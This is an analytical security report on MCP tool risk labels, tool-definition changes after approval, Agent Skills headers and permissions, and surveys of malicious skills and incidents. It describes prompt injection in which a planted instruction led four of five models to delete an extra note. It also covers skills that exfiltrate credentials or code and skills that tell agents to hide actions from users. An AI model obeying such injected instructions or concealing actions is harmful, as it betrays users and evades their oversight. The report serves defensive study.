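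An interest group is considering several new annotations, and the post also offers some tentative questions for judging such proposals. One is whether the proposed annotation is "a hint or a contract". If an annotation is useful only when it's true, the maintainers think it belongs somewhere that can enforce it, such as the authorization layer or the software that runs the tool. By that test, a statement that a tool connects only to GitHub's API should not be an annotation. The rule is sound, but the tool definition has no other field where a host could find the statement and enforce it.

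### How many servers set the labels, and do hosts use them?

Trofimov and Novikov found that about 74% of the 98,291 tools returned by the remote servers in their study had at least one label. But one publisher supplied 45% of the tools and set all four labels on each of them, apparently from a template. Without that publisher, the share with at least one label falls to 52.8%.

The figure is lower among local servers. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 packages at random from the official registry and tried to start each one without repairing it or supplying credentials. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no labels. Server authors seem to decide once for a whole server, since 72 servers labelled every tool and 122 labelled none. In an earlier set of hand-picked servers, only 41.5% of tools lacked labels, so studies of well-known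 servers probably overstate adoption.

The presence of a label is weak evidence that its author thought about risk. Trofimov and Novikov found `destructiveHint` on 65.8% of tools, but it has no meaning on a tool that is also marked read-only. Only 12.9% of tools had a value that applied, and 3.1% were marked destructive.

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked the accuracy of the labels against the code of tools that delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They sampled 1,000 source repositories from the registry and had two language models from different companies classify the tools. They estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive label nor any confirmation step of their own. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 43% to 88%, because their software for finding tools missed many of them.

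Missing labels would do little harm if hosts treated unlabeled tools as risky, as the specification intends. Yao and colleagues examined 41 popular open-source hosts and development kits. By default, 32 of them run ordinary tool calls without asking for approval and seven ask regardless of the label, so a destructive label changed nothing in these 39. Of the other two, one uses a language model to decide, and Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, bases the decision on annotations.

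In a live test, Yao and colleagues built a server with a note-deleting tool, labelled the tool as destructive, and planted an instruction in a list of notes telling the model to delete one more note. They ran the test through four development kits with five inexpensive models. One model never attempted the extra deletion. The other four attempted it 180 times in this version of the test, and every attempt succeeded.

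Yao and colleagues also paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of the 25 full applications among the hosts. In 60.7% of the pairs, nothing guaranteed that a person would approve the call. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, based on their documentation, lowered the share to 47.5%.

If every host prompted unless a label marked the tool as safe, the figure for the 25 applications would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools labelled as safe. Including the tools that the software initially missed, this share is at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts. Some of these labels may be accurate, because the models classified a few reversible actions as destructive. Missing labels still appear to be a much larger problem than false ones, and prompting by default would prevent most of it.

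The drawback is more prompts. Among tools that the software misidentified as destructive, the applications would ask the user in 82.6% of pairs, up from 32.5%. Users who see that many requests may start approving them without reading them. The maintainers' post describes a similar split in demand, in which developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction while large companies want more labels than currently exist.

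Servers can also ask for confirmation themselves. Since June 2025, MCP has included *elicitation*, which lets a server ask the user a question through the host. Many hosts don't support it, and the specification doesn't specify what a server should do when it can't ask. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that ask by default before a destructive action. If the host can't relay the question, 130 of them can still run without a person's answer, either by proceeding anyway or by accepting a confirmation flag that the model can set itself.

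### Can a tool change after the user approves it?

A user who approves a tool has seen at most a name, a description and a list of inputs, and the server can change all of these later. Under the current specification, the list of tools may change, and a server that supports change notices should send one to hosts that have asked for them. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, gives the example of a security team that approves a server's file-reading tool. Weeks later, an attacker takes over the server and adds instructions to the tool's description telling the model to send the files elsewhere. Security researchers call this kind of switch a rug pull.

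*SchemaCaps* (2026) describes a test of how existing software handles such a change. A server offered a file-reading tool, then altered it mid-session. The new version dropped its sandbox restriction and added an input for a web address, but kept the same name and description. The official TypeScript and Python development kits both sent a call that only the new version would accept. VS Code's source code suggests that a user's earlier approval would still apply after such a change, because the editor identifies tools by name. Claude Code's documentation describes permission rules that also match on names. The security scanner mcp-scan gave no warning because it computed its digest from the description alone.

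A host could catch the change without protocol support by pinning the tool's definition. When the user approves a tool, the host would store a digest of the entire definition. Each time the server sent its list again, the host would compute a new digest and ask the user for approval again if it differed from the stored one. Server authors would not have to do anything, so *p* is already 1 in the earlier adoption formula, and protection rises directly with the share of installs on hosts that pin. Pinning is therefore unusually easy to add later, and there is less reason for a host to skip it than to ignore permissions that hardly anyone declares.

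Pinning would also interrupt users when a change only corrects spelling. *SchemaCaps* proposes instead that the host ask only if a change gives the tool wider powers. But a server can change a tool's behaviour while narrowing its inputs or editing only its description, and the host would then accept the new definition without asking.

How often users would see such prompts is uncertain. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked each server's registry description for 89 days. Afsar reports that only 8.6% of the 19,099 servers rewrote theirs, and that the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. Tool definitions may change more often than these short descriptions, but registry data can't show whether they do. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) points out that the registry keeps no versions of tool definitions.

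Pinning a definition also does not stop the code behind it from changing. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives an example from GitHub's MCP server. If a host asks version 1.4 to create a repository and gives only a name, the repository is private. Version 1.3 makes it public. An operator who rolls back to the older version could therefore expose code that was meant to be private. The definitions differ in this case, so a host that pinned them and fetched the list again would notice. But the paper also reports releases with matching definitions in which the same call had different security effects, such as releases of the reference server for Git. The user of a local server could also pin the whole package, but a remote server's operator can replace the code at any time, and the host sees only the responses.

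Several people have proposed adding digests or signatures to the protocol. *ETDI* (Bhatt et al., 2025) proposes that servers prove their identity cryptographically and give each tool definition a fixed version, so that any change would need fresh approval. SEP-1766, a formal proposal to the maintainers, would require servers to publish a digest for every tool. It was still open on May 1, 2026, according to *ADR-004* (2026), a design note from MCP Hangar, a project that had already built the main part of the proposal. An Internet-Draft on the website of the IETF, the internet's standards body, includes rules for signing and pinning tool definitions, though anyone can submit such a draft and most never become standards. The July 2026 revision of the protocol adopted none of these proposals.

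The maintainers have nevertheless required hosts to reject some tools. In the July revision, a tool definition can mark certain inputs for copying into web request headers, where network equipment can read them. If a definition breaks the rules for these markings, a host that connects over the web must drop that tool and keep the others. A similar rule could require hosts to drop tools with invalid signatures, but it would not stop unsigned tools unless the maintainers also required every tool to be signed.

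Agents use the Agent2Agent protocol to find each other and delegate work. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that gives its name, address, abilities and login requirements. Since version 0.3, released in July 2025, a card can include signatures over its contents in the widely used JSON Web Signature format. The signatures are optional, so an attacker can strip them from a card, as from a skill, and still have the card accepted unless the agents that read it refuse unsigned cards.

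## What can an agent skill declare about itself, and what can it not?

MCP defines four risk labels for each tool, but few hosts act on them. A skill's header can have six fields, and only `allowed-tools` concerns what the skill may do. It lists the tools the skill can use without the host having to ask the user first, not all the tools it is permitted to use.

### The six fields

*From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) reports how often skill authors fill in each field. The sample contained 18,463 skills from the skills.sh registry and 23,199 from 5,876 software projects on GitHub. The percentages below cover the 29,450 skills left after excluding those unrelated to software engineering. The rules below come from the current specification.

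| Field | Rule | Registry skills with it | Project skills with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `name` | Required; up to 64 lowercase letters, digits and hyphens, matching the folder's name | 99.8% | 98.4% |
| `description` | Required; up to 1,024 characters | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| `license` | Optional; the name of a licence or of a bundled licence file | 16.1% | 9.1% |
| `compatibility` | Optional; up to 500 characters of free text | 4.0% | 3.2% |
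| `metadata` | Optional; any pairs of text keys and values | 13.1% | 10.4% |
| `allowed-tools` | Optional and experimental; tools approved in advance | 15.0% | 12.5% |

A skill's name identifies it only within the location where a host looks for skills. Two people can each publish a skill called `release-notes`, and nothing in the header proves which of them wrote the copy on a user's machine.

The model receives a skill's description at startup, even if nobody uses the skill. Because the model selects skills by their descriptions, authors have a reason to write persuasive ones. An author can describe a skill as "officially verified", and the header contains nothing the host can use to check that claim.

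The `license` field states the legal terms for reuse. Authors can identify themselves under `metadata`, where the specification's example has `author: example-org` and `version: "1.0"`. These are unverified claims, and they can disappear when someone copies the skill. Gao and colleagues examined 188 skills that developers had altered while copying them from the registry. In 33, the developers had changed provenance or distribution details, for example by removing the licence and the author's name.

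The `compatibility` field is for requirements such as particular programs or internet access. The specification says that most skills don't need it. The validator supplied with the specification checks that a header is well formed and follows the naming rules. A skill could pass this check without mentioning that its scripts need the internet.

### What `allowed-tools` approves

The specification gives the example `allowed-tools: Bash(git:*) Bash(jq:*) Read`, where Bash is the tool that runs shell commands and jq is a program for processing data files. In Claude Code, once someone invokes a skill with this line, the agent can run any git or jq command and read files without stopping for approval. Pandey and colleagues point out that the agent can still call any tool not on the list.

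A skill's `allowed-tools` list exempts tools from the host's usual approval rules, but it doesn't block the tools it leaves out. A skill that hasn't listed Python can still run it, whereas a mobile app can't use the camera without declaring that permission. The host treats the Python call as it would have without the skill, which may mean asking the user. If the user has already approved all shell commands for the session, the host won't ask. An empty `allowed-tools` list adds no exemptions, but it doesn't restrict a skill the way an empty permissions list restricts a mobile app to very little access.

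Developers can pre-approve tools with a similar setting in Anthropic's Agent SDK, and Anthropic draws the same distinction there. The setting determines whether a call is approved, not whether the model has access to the tool. The SDK also has a mode that denies any unapproved call without asking. Pre-approvals do act as a limit in that mode, but the developer running the agent chooses it, and a skill's author can't impose it.

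The list is also too coarse to work as a set of permissions. As grith observes, `Read` doesn't specify which files, and `Bash(git:*)` doesn't specify which repository, server or credentials. A skill that lists `Bash(git:*)` could push a company's private code to a stranger's server without an approval prompt. The specification doesn't define standard tool names either. `Bash` and `Read` are Claude Code's names, so developers of other hosts have to work out which of their own tools match.

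The field grants approval, so authors have no good way to use it for disclosure. Suppose the author of a release-notes skill wants users to know that it runs git, GitHub's command-line program and Python. If the author lists all three, hosts that honour the field will stop prompting users before running them. If the author leaves them out, users still get the prompts but no warning in the header. The author could describe them under `compatibility` instead, but hosts can't act on free text.

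A skill's pre-approvals are part of its folder, so if a developer adds the skill to a shared project, everyone who copies the project gets them too. Often the only safeguard is a prompt to trust the project as a whole, and people who see it every time they open a project may accept it without thinking about skills.

### How different hosts read the same header

Some hosts enforce `allowed-tools` when a skill runs, some treat it as advice and others don't read it. The official guide for host developers, Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent*, doesn't mention the field. It recommends that a host store at least each skill's name, description and location on disk.

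The guide also recommends that the host load a skill even if its name is too long or doesn't match its folder, and log a warning. The host should skip a skill only if the description is missing or the header is unreadable. Claude Code is more lenient and makes every field optional, according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*. If the name is missing, Claude Code uses the folder's name, and if the description is missing, it uses the first paragraph of the instructions.

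Leniency helps skills written for one host work in another, which is a main purpose of a shared format. But it also means that even the two required fields are not required in practice. Hosts are currently asked to refuse a skill only if its description is missing or its header is unreadable, and some hosts accept skills without a description. If the maintainers later added a compulsory permissions block, they would be asking hosts to refuse skills for a new reason.

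Other information may not reach the model. Hosts can load a skill either by letting the model read the file or through a dedicated tool, and most hosts with a dedicated tool strip the header before passing on the instructions. If an author writes under `compatibility` that a skill needs internet access, these hosts don't pass the note to the model and have no rule for acting on it themselves.

Host developers also add their own fields. *Frontmatter Compatibility*, an online reference to these additions, warns that other platforms silently ignore them. This matters most when the field is a restriction. In Claude Code, for example, `disable-model-invocation` stops the model from starting a skill on its own. Anthropic's example is a skill that deploys to production, which a developer would normally want to start by hand. In a host that doesn't recognise the field, the model can start the deployment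 itself. The restriction fails open, as a new permissions block would in old hosts.

Hosts differ in which skill they use when two have the same name. The guide describes a "universal convention" that a skill in the current project overrides one with the same name in the user's personal folder. Claude Code does the reverse. Suppose a developer has a personal skill called `code-review` and opens a stranger's repository that contains another with that name. A host that follows the guide will run the stranger's version, while Claude Code will run the developer's own. Claude Code's order is safer, although a team might reasonably want its project's version to take priority.

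The guide suggests that hosts consider loading a project's skills only after the user has marked the project as trusted. It also advises hosts to exempt skill folders from prompts about file access, so that the user doesn't have to approve every reference file the model opens. This is reasonable for files that came with the skill, since the user has already chosen to load them.

Many hosts look for skills in a shared folder, `.agents/skills/`, so a skill that a user installs through one host becomes available in the others that use the folder. Someone might install a skill in a host that asks before every command and later find it active in one that doesn't. Claude Code's documentation lists only Claude Code's own folders, not the shared one.

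Claude Code can also run commands before the model reads the skill. An author can put a shell command in the body of SKILL.md, and when the skill loads, Claude Code runs the command and replaces it with its output. Anthropic's example inserts a list of the user's uncommitted changes for the model to summarise. The model cannot check such a command before it runs, and the standard header has no field for declaring one to the host.

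### What skills declare and what they can do

Across both groups in Gao and colleagues' sample, about 13.6% of skills use `allowed-tools`. Pandey and colleagues found 12.7% in their October 2026 study. The two teams drew their samples in largely different ways, so the overall share is probably about one skill in seven or eight.

For *We scanned 17,000 Claude Code skills. 39% run shell commands*, skil-lock, which makes a tool for tracking changes in skills, searched 17,065 skills for shell commands, web addresses and file paths. Of these, 6,615 ran shell commands, but only 690 listed Bash, the tool that runs them, in their tools field. Even if all 690 were among the 6,615, about nine in ten of the skills that ran shell commands did not list Bash.

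The scan used the first 500 results of a GitHub search, plus three official collections, so it was not a random sample. About 28% of the skills were copies of others in the set. The software detected only commands written out in full, so it would have missed an instruction in plain English such as "upload the report". The true share of skills that lead an agent to run commands is therefore probably higher than 39%.

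Pandey and colleagues went further and checked each declaration against the contents of the skill's folder. They scanned listings on the marketplaces skillsmp and ClawHub in July and August 2026. They excluded the most popular skills, which already receive scrutiny, and those that nobody seemed to use. A language model read each folder, and an agent ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox while the researchers logged its programs, tool calls and network traffic.

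Half of the listings contained evidence that they could run shell commands. About 35% could read files, 31% could write them, 31% could send data over the network and 13% could reach credentials such as passwords or access keys. Seven in ten had at least one of these abilities. These figures describe what a skill could do with the access the agent already has, and most such skills were not written to cause harm.

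For the 770 listings that declared any tools, the researchers compared the list with the folder in five categories that both could express. They had to leave out credentials, because the field has no way to mention them. Although 59% of the lists omitted something the skill could do, 39% included something it didn't appear to need. The two groups overlap:

| What the declaration did | Listings | Share of the 770 |
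|---|---|---|
| Only understated | 300 | 39% |
| Only overstated | 147 | 19% |
| Understated one ability and overstated another | 157 | 20% |
| Matched | 166 | 22% |

Skill authors tended to leave out shell commands and network access, and to list file reading unnecessarily. The sandbox runs offer some support for this. Of the skills with declarations, 91 used at least one of the comparable abilities, and 54 of those used one they had not declared. But the researchers usually had no run without the skill for comparison, so the agent may have used some of these abilities anyway.

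Most of the understatement came from ClawHub, where 88% of the declarations were incomplete, compared with 31% on skillsmp (about 118 of 382). Only 166 listings in the whole study matched, so at least 95 of the remaining skillsmp declarations must have been overstated. Some of the 118 may have been overstated as well, so the two errors could be about equally common on skillsmp. The finding that skills understate more often than they overstate therefore holds for the combined sample but may not hold for every marketplace.

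Understating may also be less of a fault than the word suggests. If an author omits the shell from a list of pre-approvals, the user is still prompted before the skill uses it, which is the cautious choice. But an incomplete list misleads a reviewer who treats it as an inventory. Overstating does more damage while the skill is running, because the host stops prompting the user about tools the skill doesn't need. Asking for more than necessary widens access in mobile apps too, but there the user can at least see the limits in a complete and accurate list.

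The lack of a way to declare access to credentials matters more than either kind of error. Pandey and colleagues found 397 listings that could both reach credentials and send data over the network. Most probably do so for good reasons, such as logging in to a service. A careful user would still want to know about that combination before installing a skill, but even an honest author can't declare it in `allowed-tools`.

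The exact figures warrant caution. Some of the researchers work at Metano Labs, which built the scanner, and nobody outside the company has evaluated it. When they scanned 89 listings again, 84% received the same verdict on whether they were malicious, but the researchers don't report how often the list of abilities stayed the same. One publisher accounted for 266 of the listings. None of this affects the count of skills that declare nothing, which required only reading the headers.

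### Versions, updates and copies

The header has no version field, so the specification's example puts the version under `metadata`. pynydus, a small programming library that handles skills, adds a separate `version` field and sets it to "1.0" if the author leaves it out. A skill labelled 1.0 may therefore be a first stable release or one whose author didn't specify a version.

The specification has no version number either, as KIberblick's *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (2026) noted in October, so an author can't state which version of the rules a skill follows. If the maintainers add a permissions block, a host can't distinguish a skill written before the block existed from one whose author chose to omit it. Anthropic has proposed versioned releases, but these would help only if each skill also named the release it was written for.

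For now, the format relies on git for versioning. Agent Skills describes skills as "portable, version-controlled folders", and git gives every commit, or saved state of a repository, an identifier computed from its contents. A host that stored this identifier could fetch the same files again. But most loaders, the programs that fetch and read skills, take whatever is on the repository's main branch at the time. Some let the user choose a commit, and fewer record which commit they fetched.

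Software projects often keep a lockfile, a list of installed components that lets colleagues install the same ones. Lockfiles for skills typically record a name and version but no digest of the files. An author can then change what version 1.0 contains, and the next person to install it will get different files. Some registries also make a deleted skill's name available to others after a fixed period. If a stranger registers it, anyone whose lockfile still lists the name could receive the stranger's skill.

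Installers can fix much of this without any change to the format. The independent installer ski stores an integrity value for each skill in its lockfile and checks it before writing the files, so colleagues get the files someone approved. Like pinning an MCP tool definition, this protects the installer's users even if skill authors do nothing.

The protection ends once the files are on disk. Claude Code watches its skill folders and picks up edits to SKILL.md during a session, so any program able to write to the folder can change the instructions after the check. A digest of the folder also doesn't cover software that the skill downloads, which can change while the folder stays the same. Of the 2,871 listings in Pandey and colleagues' study that depended on outside packages or other components, 99% had at least one dependency with no fixed version.

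Loaders that update skills at launch usually reinstall every listed skill without checking whether the new version needs more access. A minor update could start using the developer's cloud credentials, and the host would still treat it as the skill the user had accepted.

Many skills never receive updates. Gao and colleagues traced 2,462 software-engineering skills from projects back to the registry and found that developers had copied about three quarters of them almost word for word. Developers never edited 1,295 of the copies afterwards, and the originals of 40% of these had since changed. If any of those changes fixed a security flaw, the unedited copies still contain it.

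Quasa's *Agent Skills Reached 3.8 Million Files* (2026) reports that 50.5% of the 3,797,117 SKILL.md files in the GitSkills dataset are exact copies of others. Destefanis and colleagues collected the dataset from 282,200 public GitHub repositories.

Digests would be useful here even without signatures. A host could compute a skill's digest and look it up in a list of skills a reviewer had approved, whatever name or header the copy carried. A list of known bad skills would be much weaker, because an attacker could avoid a match by changing one character. Changing one character in an approved skill would also stop it from matching, so a host that loaded only approved skills would have to refuse every local edit until someone reviewed it.

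### The case for a small format

Anthropic says skills work across so many agents because they are simple. Within weeks of the launch in October 2025, developers had published thousands of skills on GitHub and written loaders for Codex, Cursor and OpenCode, which are other organisations' coding agents.

The company's counts of 1 million skills and nearly 280 million installs both come from a single registry, skills.sh, over seven months, according to Jones's *Agent Skills*, a post for the foundation that now hosts the format. The count of skills is Vercel's own (*Vercel counts a million skills in seven months*, 2026). It leaves out skills that people share only by copying folders, and probably includes many that hardly anyone uses. When Gao and colleagues queried the registry in March 2026, fewer than 20,000 skills had at least 20 installs, though the registry has grown a lot since.

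Even with these qualifications, adoption has been fast, and the format's simplicity is a plausible reason. To support skills, a host needs little more than the ability to read files, which most coding agents already had. If the format had required hosts to enforce a permissions block, each would have needed a sandbox that also controlled every program a skill started. Outside developers could hardly have built that for three different agents in a few weeks.

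But large AI companies also backed skills at a time when agent use was growing quickly. No format with permissions had equal support, so nobody can say how much a stricter design would have reduced adoption.

The day after the specification came out, Willison (2025) called it "deliciously tiny" but also "quite heavily under-specified" in a note titled *Agent Skills*. Willison gave two examples: `metadata`, where authors can invent any names they like, and `allowed-tools`, for which support "may vary between agent implementations". The October 2026 text of the specification still contains both passages.

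Simplicity is a good reason to leave enforcement to the hosts, but a poor excuse for this vagueness. The specification could have included a sentence explaining that `allowed-tools` doesn't block anything, and another setting standard names for a skill's author and version, without requiring hosts to build anything. Still, a detailed permission vocabulary might have been wrong in December 2025, before people had much experience with skills, and marking `allowed-tools` as experimental left room to change it.

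Turning `allowed-tools` into a real permission by changing what it means would now be hard. If hosts began to block every tool that a skill had not listed, most of the skills with a list in Pandey and colleagues' sample would lose access to something they appear able to use. Hosts would also have to either break the far larger number of skills with no list or leave them unrestricted.

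## Would permissions or signatures have stopped the attacks seen so far?

Most skills declare no permissions, and most are harmless. But researchers have confirmed hundreds of malicious ones, which typically steal credentials or install malware. A host that enforced permissions could have prevented or limited much of this harm. Signatures would have helped less often, mainly where attackers copied or changed someone else's skill.

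### How common are malicious skills?

In the best-documented large scan, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), university researchers Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two sites that index skills on GitHub. Pattern-matching software and a language model flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The researchers ran these in isolated containers stocked with fake credentials, and 762 set off at least one alarm, for example by sending the credentials to an outside address. Two researchers reviewed the 762 and agreed that 157 were malicious. They counted a skill as malicious only if it showed at least one of six behaviours, such as stealing credentials or hiding a function from its description, and looked like deliberate abuse rather than a bug.

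The 157 confirmed malicious skills are 0.16% of the sample, but the true number is higher. When the researchers checked 413 of the flagged skills that they had not confirmed, 1.9% were attacks that their tests had missed. At that rate, the 4,130 unconfirmed skills would include about 80 more. Another 93.2% of the 413 had triggers that never fired during the 60-second test, and the researchers don't report how many of those were malicious. They also never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern.

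In *Technical Report*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) at the security company Snyk audited 3,984 skills, mostly from ClawHub, the registry for an agent called OpenClaw. They reviewed flagged skills by hand and confirmed 76 as malicious. They also found 1,467 skills with some kind of issue, including careless handling of passwords, and 534 of these had at least one critical issue. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeats the 1,467 figure but wrongly describes it as a count of malicious payloads.

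Wang and colleagues, at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and Ant Group, also ran their own scan. The security company ESET has published the largest count, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026). JFrog, which sells package-management software, has published a count but no rate.

| Who counted | Sample | What counted as malicious | Result |
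|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (universities) | 98,380 skills from two indexes | Harmful behaviour plus signs of intent, agreed by two reviewers | 157 (0.16%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (Snyk, vendor) | 3,984 skills, mostly from ClawHub | Payloads such as malware or data theft, confirmed by hand | 76 (1.9%) |
| Wang and colleagues (university and company) | 150,108 skills from seven registries | Flagged by their software, then confirmed by hand | 400 (0.27%) |
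| ESET (vendor) | About 900,000 skills | "Directly malicious" | Over 3,000 (0.3%) |
| JFrog (vendor) | Skills among 18.2 billion files of all kinds | "High-impact payloads" | 969 (no rate) |

VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, analysed 35,878 submitted skills for a report published in October, according to its follow-up post, *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026). These skills are not a random sample of any registry. Some users submit files they already suspect, so the malicious share of submissions is a poor guide to the chance of meeting a malicious skill in a marketplace.

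The rates in the table aren't comparable either. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco for a count of over 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, roughly 20% of the registry. That rate is ten times Snyk's, even though it implies a registry of about 4,000 skills, almost exactly the size of Snyk's sample. Timing may explain part of the gap, since attackers upload skills in batches. Snyk's researchers also say they ran out of time to review everything their software had flagged.

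Republished copies also distort the rates. Snyk counted a malicious skill again each time it reappeared under a new name, while Wang and colleagues removed duplicates first. In the university study, one publisher accounted for 85 of the 157 malicious skills. Without that publisher, the rate falls from 0.16% to 0.07%.

None of these figures measures how many people a malicious skill reaches. Snyk found no critical issues in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, which suggests a typical user's risk is lower than the ClawHub rate. But five months later, a single campaign on skills.sh had 1.7 million recorded installs.

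### Five incidents and three safeguards

*Towards Secure Agent Skills*, which also documented how differently hosts treat `allowed-tools`, analyses seven incidents. They were chosen for their different root causes, so they show the range of attacks but not how often each kind occurs. The table shows what each safeguard would have done in five of them, assuming that the host enforces a permissions block like the one sketched earlier for the release-notes skill and that the user grants only what the skill's stated job requires.

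| Incident | Enforced permissions | Verified provenance | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware in a GIF converter (demonstration, December 2025) | Prevented | No difference | No difference |
| Project code sent to outsiders (demonstration, February 2026) | Prevented | No difference | No difference |
| ClawHavoc, credential theft through ClawHub (attack, early 2026) | Limited | Limited | Limited, through faster removal |
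| Skill with outside instructions, reportedly 26,000 agents (test, June 2026) | Limited | No difference | No difference |
| Credential theft through skills.sh (attack, July 2026) | Largely prevented | Limited | Limited |

### What network and file limits would have blocked

In the first demonstration, researchers at Cato Networks built a skill that converted images to GIFs. A bundled script also downloaded the MedusaLocker ransomware, which encrypted the user's files while the agent received normal-looking output. A GIF converter does not need network access, so an enforced network limit would have stopped the download. If the ransomware had already been in the skill's folder, file limits would have confined the damage to the images the user had shared.

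A signature would not have stopped the harmful script, because the people who wrote it also published it and could have signed it with a valid key. Accurate provenance would have pointed to their own repository. This is the simplest case that signing cannot prevent, since it requires no stolen key or compromised build system.

The security company Mitiga ran the other demonstration. It published a supposed testing tool on skills.sh, inflated the download count, and showed that the skill could send a developer's entire codebase to an outside server in four interactions, with nothing in the audit log. File limits would have helped little, because a testing tool has to read the code it tests. The network limit would have stopped the transfer if the user refused to let the tool contact Mitiga's server, but an attacker could give that server a plausible purpose. Liu and colleagues, for example,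 found a workflow skill that sent stolen credentials to an address it presented as an analytics service.

These two incidents don't support a conclusion as strong as that of *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, which is that the most severe threats come from the framework's structure and that incremental fixes alone cannot address any of them. A host could block every outgoing connection by default and ask the user about each new address without changing the format. A binding declaration would make this much less annoying, since the user could approve a short list once, but blocking doesn't require one.

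A harder limit on permissions is that a skill can do harm using only the access its job requires. Liu and colleagues describe an email skill with instructions for the agent to copy every message to an attacker and not mention it. The skill needed to send email, and a permission to do that doesn't usually specify the recipients. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a stock-analysis tool that passed the user's queries through a server the attacker controlled. A plausible manifest would have listed that server as the source of market data, and most users would have allowed it.

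### ClawHavoc and the value of knowing the publisher

Koi Security disclosed the ClawHavoc campaign on February 1, 2026. By February 5 another security company, Antiy, had attributed at least 1,184 malicious ClawHub skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The attackers gave the skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated download counts to rank higher in the listings. Once installed, the skills stole API keys, login keys, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Anyone with an account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub.

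How far permissions would have helped depends on whether the agent or the user ran the malware. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 (86.3%) told the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite first. iTnews' *Under malware threat, runaway AI agent project OpenClaw turns to Google's VirusTotal* describes a very popular skill of this kind, named "Twitter", whose required dependency installed password-stealing software on Macs. The host can block an installation by the agent, but if the user pastes a command into a terminal, the program runs outside the host and the skill's permissions don't apply to it.

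On signatures, *Towards Secure Agent Skills* argues that verified publishers and names tied to their identities would prevent attacks that use lookalike names. That seems too optimistic, because someone who registers `release-note` to catch users looking for `release-notes` owns that name and can validly sign for it. Registries would also need to ban confusingly similar names, or hosts would have to show the publisher's verified identity prominently enough for users to notice that it was wrong.

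Signing would have made the cleanup faster. If ClawHub had required signatures and given each publisher one key, blocking the busiest account's key would have disabled 677 skills (57% of the total) at once. Hosts that checked for blocked keys could also have disabled copies already on users' machines. Attackers could have opened more accounts, so the benefit would have depended on how much effort or money they needed to get each verified identity.

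Provenance may be more useful than the five incidents suggest. The publisher behind 85 of the malicious skills in Liu and colleagues' study impersonated 85 brands, in industries from finance to healthcare. A host that showed "published by an unknown individual" beside a well-known company's name would have given users a reason to hesitate. The study also found a copy of a legitimate presentation skill that was 98.3% identical to the original, with three added lines that made it upload the user's files. Provenance would have shown that the copy came from a different source. But many honest developers also publish unofficial skills for other companies' products, so users would have to know when to expect an official one.

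### A campaign that outlived its removal

The July 2026 campaign on skills.sh collected login keys, cloud credentials and package-publishing tokens from developers' machines and automated build systems. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that the attackers cloned existing skills and later added credential-stealing code. Zenity Labs, part of a company that sells security for AI agents, reported the 1.7 million installs. That number may overstate the harm, because the incident analysis lists inflating download counts as one of the campaign's methods.

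Few skills need a developer's login keys, cloud credentials and publishing tokens all at once. A host that withheld every secret a skill had not declared would have stopped most of the theft. But skills that deploy software do need cloud credentials, so the host would have had to rely on the network list to prevent their theft.

Signatures could have helped in two ways. A clone could not have carried the original author's valid signature, although users used to unsigned skills would hardly have noticed that it was missing. If hosts had also tied each approval to a digest of the skill's files, the later addition would have prompted existing users to approve the skill again, but anyone who installed it after the change would have seen no such prompt.

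The platforms removed the listings and repositories within twelve hours of hearing from Zenity. By then other sites had mirrored the skill, and those copies remained, as did the copies on users' machines. The Agent Skills format includes no way to notify a host that a skill has been withdrawn. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* says a fix would require a revocation channel in the specification, and here its conclusion seems right. A single host company could keep a list of blocked digests for its own users, but the list would not reach anyone using a different host.

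### Instructions that arrive after review

In June 2026, AIR, a company that sells security products, tested what reviewers would miss if a skill kept its instructions outside its own files. AIR submitted a skill to an open-source collection and advertised it on Instagram after the maintainers had reviewed and accepted it. The skill's files were harmless and directed the agent to a documentation page that AIR controlled. AIR changed that page after the skill passed review.

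Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked the skill safe. The new instructions collected only the user's email address. The figure of roughly 26,000 agents is AIR's own. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* says that AIR "obtained control" of them, but Constantin reports only that AIR claimed to have reached them. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the skill's submission and review through GitHub's public record, which supports AIR's account of how the skill got in.

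A signature on the skill would have stayed valid throughout, because none of its files changed. For the same reason, a host that required new approval after any change would not have asked for it. Provenance would have correctly recorded that the skill came from a reviewed public repository, which might even have reassured people. AIR could have signed the documentation page as well, but it would then have signed the new version too. A signed page protects users only from an outsider who takes over the website.

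Permissions would have limited the damage without preventing the attack. The skill appeared to need to read its own documentation, so a user would probably have allowed the connection that later delivered the new instructions. The same connection could have been used to send out an email address. But if the new instructions had told the agent to read login keys or delete files, a host that enforced the skill's original limits could have refused. This assumes that the host can apply a skill's limits to whatever the model does after reading the skill, which is difficult.

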